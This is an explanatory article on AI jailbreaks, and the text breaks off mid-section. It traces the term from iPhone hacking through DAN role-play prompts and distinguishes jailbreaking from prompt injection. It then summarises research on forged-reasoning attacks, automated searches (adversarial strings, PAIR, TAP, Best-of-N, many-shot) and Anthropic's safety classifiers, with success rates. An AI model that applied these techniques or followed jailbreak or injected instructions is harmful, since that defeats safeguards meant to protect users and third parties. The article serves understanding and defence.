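# "Jailbreak": from phone hacking to prompts that defeat AI safety training

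## What "jailbreak" means, from locked phones to chatbots

In artificial intelligence, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer's safeguards are meant to prevent. The target is usually a chatbot built on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The user usually describes a game, a story or some special circumstance in ordinary language, and the chatbot then answers a question it would otherwise refuse. Safeguards are all the measures a developer uses against misuse, including training the model to refuse, separate programs that screen requests, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Owners of the first iPhone used the word "jailbreak" in 2007 for getting around Apple's restrictions, ChatGPT users adopted it in 2022, and in June 2026 a reported jailbreak of a commercial model prompted a US export-control order.

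### The iPhone's jail

Apple put the first iPhone on sale on 29 June 2007. The phone ran a form of the Unix operating system, which has a function called chroot ("change root") that limits how much of a disk a program can reach. The root is the top folder, which contains all the others. After chroot, a program treats some lower folder as the root and cannot reach anything above it. Programmers call this confinement a chroot jail, according to an O'Reilly handbook of iPhone hacks. Apple applied it to the service that received files from iTunes, the program owners used to copy music and photos from a computer, so that the service could write to only one media folder.

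A hobbyist group called the iPhone Dev Team wanted the phone to work with any carrier, which required access to the rest of the disk. They found that the phone's restore mode, which iTunes used to repair a broken phone, accepted commands that reached the whole disk. They used these commands to replace two settings files. One change let them write to the system's own part of the disk, and the other started a second file-transfer service with no jail around it. Fabien Sanglard, a programmer who later reconstructed their work from archived web pages, dates this solution to around 8 July 2007 and traces the term "jailbreak" to the chroot jail. The Apple Wiki's *iPhone Hacking Presentation*, notes from a 2009 talk by the hacker George Hotz, uses the term in the same sense in its glossary: a jailbreak "gets out of that single folder jail".

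Jailbreaking let owners run programs that Apple had not approved. Apple closed the hole with an update in September 2007, hackers found another, and this pattern continued for years. In July 2010 the US Librarian of Congress, who grants exemptions from American copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks, exempted phone jailbreaking. By then the word meant removing a restriction that a manufacturer had put on a device, and few people who used it were thinking of chroot.

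### How far the comparison holds

A chatbot's restrictions differ from a phone's because of how developers build it. In pretraining, they adjust a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model can continue almost any sort of text, including abuse and bomb recipes. Developers then use safety training to teach it to refuse certain requests. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer adjusts the parameters towards the answers they prefer. TDWI's *What Is Jailbreaking* (2026) describes the result as pattern recognition learned from a finite set of examples, while the requests people can write are endless. Finally, whoever runs the chatbot places a system prompt before every conversation, a text with instructions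 on tone, tasks and limits that users usually can't see. The model receives the system prompt and the user's words as one continuous stream.

The iPhone hackers exploited a software flaw to change files on the device, and the changes lasted until the owner restored or updated the phone. A jailbreak prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the same refusals return for the next user, or when the same user opens a new conversation.

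For this reason some people would like to drop the word. *Stop calling it jailbreaking ChatGPT*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that "jailbreak" suggests the prompt frees the model's true self. On this view, the model can write as countless characters, kind and hateful alike, because its training text contained them all. Safety training made one of them, the careful assistant, much the easiest to reach, and a jailbreak prompt steers the model to another that is no more real. Several readers replied that they had never thought of prisons. They understood the word in its computing sense, overcoming limits deliberately placed in a system, and thought it fitted. One commenter disliked the word because it makes researchers who draw out bad behaviour sound like trespassers, when they have produced evidence that the model was already unsafe.

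The readers who defended the word seem right about its purpose, since in both cases a user gets past a restriction that the maker intended. But the comparison misleads about the mechanism, which affects how the maker can fix the problem. Apple could correct the faulty code, while a chatbot's developer has no faulty line to correct and must retrain the model or put filters around it. Modifying an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is closer to jailbreaking a phone, because the user can alter the model itself and the change lasts.

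### DAN and the hobbyists

People began applying the word to language models in 2022, though it is hard to establish who did so first. The term "prompt injection" was already in circulation. On 13 May 2022 a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3, a model OpenAI released before ChatGPT, were vulnerable to a "prompt-injection attack". Simon Willison, a programmer whose September blog post made the term widely known, credits the user with coining it four months earlier. According to *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), an early academic treatment, "jailbreak" then appeared on social media as a name for the same phenomenon and became more popular on Reddit.

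OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a day users had found several ways past its refusals, and by early December people were calling them jailbreaks. Most of them had the chatbot write a scene or play a part in which it gave the forbidden answer. Earlier that year, researchers at Anthropic, a rival developer, had found that their own model would misbehave if they asked it to play a malevolent character, and they had named such requests "roleplay attacks".

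The best-known role was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a second AI that was supposedly free of OpenAI's rules. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, interviewed the Reddit user walkerspider, an electrical engineering student, who said he had thought of DAN while scrolling through a forum full of "evil" versions of ChatGPT. He wanted a neutral version, and felt the restrictions were "also limiting content that probably shouldn't have been restricted". He tested his prompt for about an hour and a half before posting it in December.

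On balance, walkerspider probably came first, although Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN* credits the first guide to another user, Seabout, who posted it on 15 December 2022. Seabout's title offered a "human version" of DAN, which suggests that readers already knew an ordinary one. Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* credits walkerspider and reproduces a conversation in which DAN gives the date as 14 December. That date is weak evidence because the character freely made things up.

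Other users soon posted their own versions of DAN. A user called AfSchool posted version 2.0 on 16 December, and David Blunk's version 3.0 followed on 9 January 2023. On 4 February a user called SessionGloomy added a game in which the character lost points for refusing and died when it had none left. Kotaku reports that users had reached version 6.0 by 7 February. A history of jailbreaking on the website Failure First covers the series up to version 13.0, whose makers adapted it for the later model GPT-4.

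DAN's version numbers climbed partly because OpenAI kept countering the prompt. Know Your Meme dates a crackdown to around version 3.0, and in early February forum users were wondering whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to stop responding to the name DAN. An account of ChatGPT's development that Willison quoted in March 2023 describes one of the company's methods, adversarial training, in which one chatbot writes attacks on another and the attacks that succeed go into the second one's training data. Sean McGregor, who founded the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that users were also helping OpenAI build its guardrails "through the examples of our queries".

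Few of these people wanted to do harm. SessionGloomy called it a fun task and was curious how popular the post would be. Blunk thought OpenAI was right to take responsibility for its model but found its filters too restrictive. The other makers Getahun interviewed agreed that some filters should exist. Much of what DAN said was worthless. It claimed it could read human thoughts, and it told one user about a secret society with a gene-targeting virus. It is easy to get a character that will say anything, but its answers are not very informative, so not every successful DAN conversation leaked dangerous knowledge.

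Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, gathered prompts of this kind on a website called Jailbreak Chat. By April 2023, according to Fortune (2023), the people trying them on chatbots including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard included anonymous Reddit users, technology workers and university professors. One prompt on the site used role-play to get instructions for picking locks.

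In "Do Anything Now", a paper named after the character, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023, and classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Researchers compare such prompts by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. Failure First reports that five of the prompts reached a rate of 0.95 on both GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and GPT-4, and that the earliest effective ones had lasted for more than 240 days. These were the best five of more than a thousand, so their rate is not a good guide to how well a typical jailbreak of the period worked. Still, anyone who could find the right forum could get past the safety training of the strongest public models nearly every time. Hobbyists had discovered role-play by trial and error, and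 researchers later attributed its success to a conflict between two things a chatbot learns, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

By 2024 many people used "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, so Willison wrote a post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, to distinguish them. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application built on top of a model. Prompt injection works because the application combines text its developer trusts with untrusted text from someone else, and Willison insists that an attack without this combination isn't prompt injection. The name is an analogy with SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the site runs it.

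Attacks can differ in who carries them out, who they harm, and whose rule they break. In the email case in the table below, the assistant is a program that reads its owner's mail and can act on it.

| Case | Who attacks | Who suffers | Whose rule breaks | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user has a chatbot play a character to get an answer it would refuse | The user | The developer, through embarrassment, or third parties if the answer helps a crime | The model developer's | Jailbreak |
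| An email contains a hidden instruction, and an assistant follows it | The sender | The assistant's owner | The owner's, and that of the application's developer | Prompt injection |
| A user gets an application to reveal its system prompt | The user | The company that wrote the prompt | The application developer's | Prompt injection, sometimes jailbreak |

Willison worried most about the email case, in which a stranger's message tells the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them. Safety training wouldn't make the assistant refuse, because forwarding sales figures is fine when its owner asks. The request is wrong only because it came from a stranger. A company that buys a filter trained on known jailbreaks may therefore block a user who is coaxing the model into a recipe for napalm and still let the stranger's email through. Willison considered prompt injection a much more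 serious problem than jailbreaking. The usual harm from a jailbreak, he wrote, was an embarrassing screenshot, and he knew of no real crime that one had made possible. He was writing in March 2024 about models far weaker than those of 2026, and that part of his argument holds up less well now than the definitions do.

Extracting a system prompt has features of both jailbreaking and prompt injection. When @himbodhisattva asked about prompt injection in 2022, the example was getting a service to repeat its original instruction, so the term's history supports calling it prompt injection. It also meets Willison's test for prompt injection, since the user's text and the developer's are in the same stream. But the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, and when one company makes both the model and the application, asking whose rule was broken doesn't distinguish the two. In January 2025 the security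 researcher Johann Rehberger obtained the system prompt of Operator, an OpenAI product that browsed the web for its users. Willison enjoyed reading it, found it better than the official documentation, and filed his post under both "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection".

Jailbreaks and prompt injections also overlap in other ways in real systems. Some developers write safety rules into the system prompt, as OpenAI did for image generation in ChatGPT, so an injection that overrides the prompt also removes the safeguard. Some defences against injection use a language model to spot suspicious text, and an attacker can jailbreak that model.

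Some standard references classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. In January 2024, Willison discussed a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that treated it as a kind of direct prompt injection, which he called a misclassification. Two widely used security catalogues, the OWASP list of top risks for language models and MITRE's ATLAS, do the same, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Pillar, which sells AI security, concedes that the grouping has some logic because both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) says he held the same view until an argument on Twitter changed his mind. Willison doubted that he could win the argument over terminology, because the meaning of a new term depends on how people use it.

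### Role confusion

People may confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection partly because the two can share a cause. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces prompt injection, and the jailbreaks that work in a similar way, to language models' failure to reliably track who is speaking.

A model receives everything as a single stream, so developers divide the stream into roles. Special markers show whether each part comes from the system prompt, the user, an outside tool such as a web page, or the model itself. Many recent models also have a role for the reasoning they write before an answer. The roles carry different authority. A model should obey its system prompt over its user, treat a web page as information and never as a command, and act on its own reasoning. An attacker cannot write the real markers, but can write text that sounds as if it came from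 a more trusted role.

To test whether that is enough, Ye and colleagues wrote fake reasoning in the style of a target model and added it to harmful requests. They tried this on six OpenAI models with the 313 requests of StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful questions. The plain requests and ordinary jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the fake reasoning, the success rate passed 80% on three of the models and was between 17% and 52% on the three from the GPT-5 family. The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Reasoning that justified an answer by some irrelevant detail of the user's clothing worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for a plausible excuse. Style mattered much more, as success fell from 61% to 10% when the researchers had another model reword the fake reasoning to remove its characteristic phrasing but keep its meaning.

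They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which role a passage was labelled with. The training data was neutral web text, with identical passages wrapped in the markers of each role, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. When applied to a conversation about gardening, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in the user's markers. Sounding like reasoning therefore had nearly the same effect on the model's internal activity as being labelled as reasoning, even when the text was labelled as the user's.

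The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues ranked 626 jailbreak attempts by how strongly the model represented the injected text as its own reasoning. The success rate was 9% at the bottom of the ranking and 90% at the top. They also tested prompt injection by giving an assistant web pages to summarise that contained a hidden command to send off a secret file, and they varied the wording around the command. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the model more strongly represented the command as coming from its user. This suggests that injected commands and forged thoughts exploit the same weakness, which gives some support to those who classify the two attacks together.

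It is less certain how widely the explanation applies. The probes need access to a model's internals. The researchers used them on four mid-sized models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, but could only observe the GPT-5 models from outside. Rewording a text may also change more than who seems to be speaking, though the hidden-command result reduces this concern because the command stayed the same and only its surroundings varied. The larger limit, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge, is that their account covers only jailbreaks that imitate a role with more authority. Walkerspider's prompt came from a user and sounded like one, so a model could identify the speaker correctly and still play DAN.

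## Why safety training can be bypassed

Most later work on prompts like DAN, which don't imitate a trusted role, starts from the explanation in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper traces jailbreaks to two features of how developers train chatbots, which it calls competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually agree, but they conflict when refusing a prompt would break an instruction or produce text that almost never occurs in the pretraining data. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to follow users' instructions and never to give away the ending of a detective novel. If a user asks for a quiz on the last chapter, with answers, the chatbot can't write a good quiz without giving away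 the ending, and nobody has decided which objective takes priority.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model has abilities in areas where nobody has taught it to refuse. If a developer uses only English examples to train a chatbot not to reveal the murderer in a novel, the chatbot may still name the murderer to a reader who asks in Welsh.

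Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude answered none. The most successful method on GPT-4, which combined several simple techniques, got answers to 94% of the requests, and the most successful on Claude got answers to 84%. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. The researchers then tried their top three methods on 317 new requests, and at least one succeeded on 96% of them for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. They labelled the answers by hand but did not score their accuracy, so these figures for failed refusals do not measure how much dangerous information the models gave out.

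Some of the tests provide evidence about the two causes. When one prompt restricted how GPT-4 could phrase its reply, GPT-4 answered a quarter of the requests. When the researchers reversed those restrictions, it answered none. They also wrote requests in an encoding that computers use to send files as text. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand them. GPT-4 could, and it answered about a third, so the more capable model had a weakness that the less capable one lacked. But Wei and colleagues could not see how the companies had trained these models, so their evidence for the causes is indirect.

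Training against a known attack helped only with that attack. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play prompt failed on it. The model even refused a harmless request written in the same style, but other methods still worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines the same weakness using compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist individually.

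Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve the problem. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they guard. This applies to separate safety classifiers as much as to training, since a filter can't block a request written in an encoding it can't read.

### From hand-written prompts to search

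Writing jailbreaks by hand took ingenuity and time. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) described a program that generated them automatically. The program searched for a string of characters that, when attached to a harmful request, made an open-weight model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The strings often looked like nonsense. They also worked on commercial models, even though the program had no access to those models' parameters.

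Zou and colleagues tried several strings on each of 388 requests and counted a request as a success if any string worked. The success rate was 87% on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and only 2% on Claude 2. Without the strings, it was no higher than 8% on any model. Keeping a model's parameters secret was therefore not enough to protect it. It is less clear why the rates varied so much between models. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been easier targets because Vicuna, one of the open models used to find the strings, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

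Later programs searched for jailbreaks written in ordinary language. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a method in which one language model writes requests to another and revises them based on the replies. Across 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 48% of the time with GPT-4 and 73% with Gemini Pro, but at most 4% with Llama 2 and two Claude models. A success on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average, while the search for nonsense strings used about 256,000 per request.

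*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) extended PAIR by exploring several revisions at once and discarding the unpromising ones. This method, TAP, succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 60% for the best earlier method, and used fewer queries. Anyone with access to two chatbots could now automate the kind of persuasion that DAN's makers had worked out by hand.

These percentages are only loosely comparable between papers because the papers used different requests and judges. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored the same eight attacks on three models using three methods, which gave average success rates of 68%, 27% and 20%.

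The simplest search method worked about as well as more sophisticated ones. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sent the same request with small random changes to its text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of 159 harmful requests when each was sent once, unaltered. The rate rose to 41% after 100 altered tries and 78% after 10,000, while GPT-4o reached 89%. The method also worked on requests sent as speech or images. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about a fifth of the time, so the attack depended more on luck than on finding the right words.

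### The arithmetic of repetition

Luck matters because a chatbot usually picks each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A model that refuses 99.9% of the time is not much of an obstacle to an attacker who can keep trying. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000.

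Measured success rates rise more slowly than this, probably because requests differ in difficulty. If all the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been equally hard, a 41% success rate after 100 tries would imply a chance of about 0.5% per try, and nearly every request should have succeeded within 1,000 tries. More than a fifth had still not succeeded after 10,000. If, for example, half the requests succeed once in 100 tries on average and the other half once in 100,000, the overall success rate after 100 tries is 32%, nearly all of it from the easy half. After 10,000 tries, virtually all of the easy half has succeeded, but the overall rate has risen only to 55%.

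Hughes and colleagues described their curves with a power law,

−log(success rate) = a × N⁻ᵇ

in which a and b are constants fitted for each model. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. That is useful to a developer who can't afford to test as many tries as an attacker might make.

Biroli (2026) disputes the power law in *Escaping Alignment*, arguing that b drifts as the number of tries grows. Biroli's alternative gives each request its own difficulty, and when fitted to at most 100 tries, it predicted results at 10,000. The tests covered five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing its text, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to commercial chatbots. On either account, an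 average success rate is a poor guide to the requests a model resists best, which may be the ones its developer cares about most.

### Long prompts

In early 2023 a typical model could take in about 4,000 tokens at once, the length of a long essay. A year later some could take a million or more. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that the extra room created a new weakness. The attack fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the harmful question the attacker wants answered. Five such exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently.

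The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Its strength also followed a power law. With n examples, the average value of −log(probability of the harmful answer) was

C × n⁻ᵅ + K

where α measures how quickly the model learns from the examples, and C and K are constants. A lower value means that the harmful answer is more likely. Harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, followed the same kind of curve. Larger models tended to have a higher α, so they needed fewer examples to go wrong.

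Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that fills a prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. Safety training increased the number of examples the attack needed, but didn't reduce the rate at which more examples made it more effective. An attacker who could fit enough examples in the prompt could still succeed. Training a model specifically against the attack also only increased the number needed. Screening and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the success rate from 61% to 2%. The weakness is hard to train away because the attack relies on the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which users want it to have.

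### How current models fare

The models these attacks broke are now obsolete, and recent models resist attacks much better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges found the answer harmful. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Claude Fable 5, and PAIR succeeded slightly less often on both. But the later Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5. TAP succeeded on 8.8% of attempts against it, and a single persuasive message, with no search, worked 7.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% on Fable 5.

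It is harder for an attacker to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many harmful requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted a technique as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. It searched by combining known techniques, either at random or with expert guidance, and neither method found a universal jailbreak on the latest Claude and GPT models. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, still had some. xAI had eliminated the ten biology jailbreaks that the expert-guided search found on Grok 4.3, but the number in each of the other four areas had stayed about the same or risen. On models that had any universal jailbreaks, the expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many as the random search, so a better search might find some on the models where these searches found none.

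### Refusals a few words deep

Several of these attacks get the model past the opening words of its reply, where it would normally refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* why this is often enough to bypass safety training.

They compared two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with their base versions, which had been through pretraining but not safety training. They took written answers to 330 harmful requests and showed both versions of a model the request and the answer up to a given point. Each version assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Qi and colleagues measured the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

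Σ p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained version gives to token v, q(v) is the base version's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the two versions agree, the divergence is zero. It was large for the first few tokens of the answer and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have done.

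A reply's opening words can also prevent harmful answers. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers started its replies with a standard refusal phrase. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin a reply. Qi and colleagues think the usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers rarely begin a harmful one and then refuse halfway through. And when developers reward or penalise a model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be corrected.

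This account explains why Zou and colleagues could succeed by searching only for an agreeable opening. It also explains some of the success of repeated attempts, since the model chooses tokens partly at random and will occasionally produce an opening that isn't a refusal. And it helps explain why refusals can be undone by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 from 1.5% to 88%.

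As one of two remedies, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 examples of answers that start out harmful and then switch to a refusal. When they supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued it harmfully 57% of the time and the retrained model 4.5%. The success rate of Zou and colleagues' attack fell from 66% to 19% on one set of requests and from 37% to 18% on another, so the retrained model was safer but still far from secure. Its score on a test of general usefulness dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

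The other remedy limits how much fine-tuning can change the first five tokens of a reply. With this limit, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 4.6% of the time after training on the 100 harmful examples, compared with 89% without it. The model could still learn ordinary tasks such as summarising conversations. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose this limit, but it would not protect an open-weight model, because users control any further training.

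### Covering behaviour or obeying the user

Jailbreaks also matter for alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, because developers use much the same methods to teach refusals as to shape the rest of a model's behaviour. The evidence may mean that these methods hide unwanted behaviour without removing it.

Qi and colleagues' measurements fit this reading well, and so does later work on small models. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models whose most likely reply to each of 100 harmful requests was a refusal. The researchers then added up the probability of the harmful replies that each model might have given instead. The totals differed by a factor of about 100, so models with the same refusal rate carried very different risks.

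*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with biology questions and found that more capable models lost less of their ability. Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost very little under nearly all the attacks. This surviving knowledge doesn't show that safety training left the models disposed to misuse it, because developers want a model that can teach biology and still decline to help with a weapon.

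Other work suggests that safety training can affect more than the first few words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, the suppression was still 2.7 times as strong. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through models' answers. Internal activity at the marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and more clearly the longer the answer had run. Models can therefore still recognise harm well into an answer, but they may have learned to do so from pretraining alone, and recognising harmful text is not the same as avoiding it.

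Some developers also train models to reason about a request before answering, which should make refusals depend less on a few opening words, but the evidence so far is mixed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, finds that newer models are generally more robust but concludes that stronger reasoning does not by itself ensure safety. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the most robust models it covered, yet the most elaborate attacks still succeeded against them roughly 53% to 80% of the time. Ye and colleagues' use of forged reasoning shows that attackers can also target the reasoning itself. "Only a cover" therefore seems a fair description of Llama 2 but too strong a claim about fine-tuning in general.

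On another reading, a jailbroken model is obeying its user. Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives supports this, because the developer trained the model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a jailbroken model follows instructions at the expense of refusing. The harmful purpose is the user's, as it is with the nonsense strings, PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N, which all extract something a user has requested. If this reading is right, jailbreaks are evidence about misuse but provide little evidence about whether a model has bad goals of its own.

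Many-shot jailbreaking fits this reading less well. Anil and colleagues used examples, without an instruction to be rude, to get Claude 2.0 to insult people who had asked harmless questions. But the attacker still chose the behaviour and put it in the prompt. Evidence of a bad goal would have to come from harmful conduct that nobody in the conversation had requested or demonstrated, and jailbreak experiments aren't designed to find that.

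The obedience reading is probably right about goals, but it leaves a problem for alignment. Any behaviour that developers teach with a narrow set of examples may fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations, and refusal is just the one researchers have tested hardest. Zou and colleagues, who use "alignment" in the narrow sense of not producing harmful content, expect their results to apply to other alignment objectives too. A jailbreak requires someone to search for it, whereas other failures would have to turn up by chance. But in a service that handles ten million conversations a day, a fault that appears in one conversation in a million would appear about ten times daily.

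## How resistance to jailbreaks is built and measured

Because safety training fails in so many ways, developers no longer rely on it alone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes defence in depth, in which an attacker has to get past several imperfect safeguards, including safety training. Safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Developers also monitor for patterns of misuse afterwards, so that they can investigate anyone who keeps setting off the classifiers, and they reserve the riskiest models for people they trust. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

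Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much protection classifiers add. They reran a random tenth of the prompts people had written to jailbreak a guarded Claude model for prize money, this time with different safeguards. A version with no safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and safety training lowered this only to 14%. Adding a classifier that screens requests lowered the rate to 2%, and adding a second that screens answers lowered it to 0.5%. The comparison probably understates the effect of safety training, since people wrote all of these prompts to get around it.

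### How a safety classifier works

To build a classifier, Anthropic starts with written rules, called a constitution, that describe allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining school chemistry and forbid helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes many requests and answers of both kinds. Other models translate these examples, paraphrase them and rework them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different forms. Finally, the developers fine-tune a language model on the labelled examples to produce the classifier.

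In the 2025 system, one classifier checks the user's request and may block it. If the request passes, the chatbot begins its answer, and after each token a second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate rises above a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. The second classifier helps with this weakness because it can stop an answer at any point.

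Lowering the classifier's threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A jailbreak that only just gets past the classifier will then usually reach something in this margin, which is unlikely to do much damage. The company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When Anthropic retrained a classifier in June 2026 to stop one reported jailbreak, the new version blocked that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

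### How well Anthropic's classifiers held up

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 183 active participants managed it. No attempt matched the detail of an unguarded model's answers on more than five questions, and many of the highest-scoring attempts had fooled the automatic grader, for example with very long answers that gained points for their length. But the prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be sold as a product.

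The success rates that Anthropic usually quotes come from a later version that guarded against chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks worked on Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Sharma and colleagues thought the automated tests suggested protection against universal jailbreaks too. The company then put a guarded model online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader that told them when they were succeeding, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

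| | Prototype, 2025 | Later version, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours, in the public test | 1,736 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One | None |
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | High | 23.7% | About 1% |

Because harmful requests are rare, even a low refusal rate can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.38% of the rest stops 95 harmful requests and about 38,000 harmless ones. At 0.05%, it still blocks about 5,000 harmless requests.

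*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which judges the answer together with the request. The older system judged them separately, so attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the request. To save money, a probe first screens all traffic using the chatbot's internal activity, and passes only about 5.5% of it to the more expensive classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computing costs.

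Attackers made 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious weakness, a technique that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on a rebuilt version of the older system. The new rate is lower, but attackers would have had about a 12% chance of finding one weakness or none even if the new system were no better. The fall in refusals is also smaller than it appears, because the rebuilt older system refused only 0.073% of traffic. No paid participant found a universal jailbreak on an intermediate version, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

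### What counts as universal

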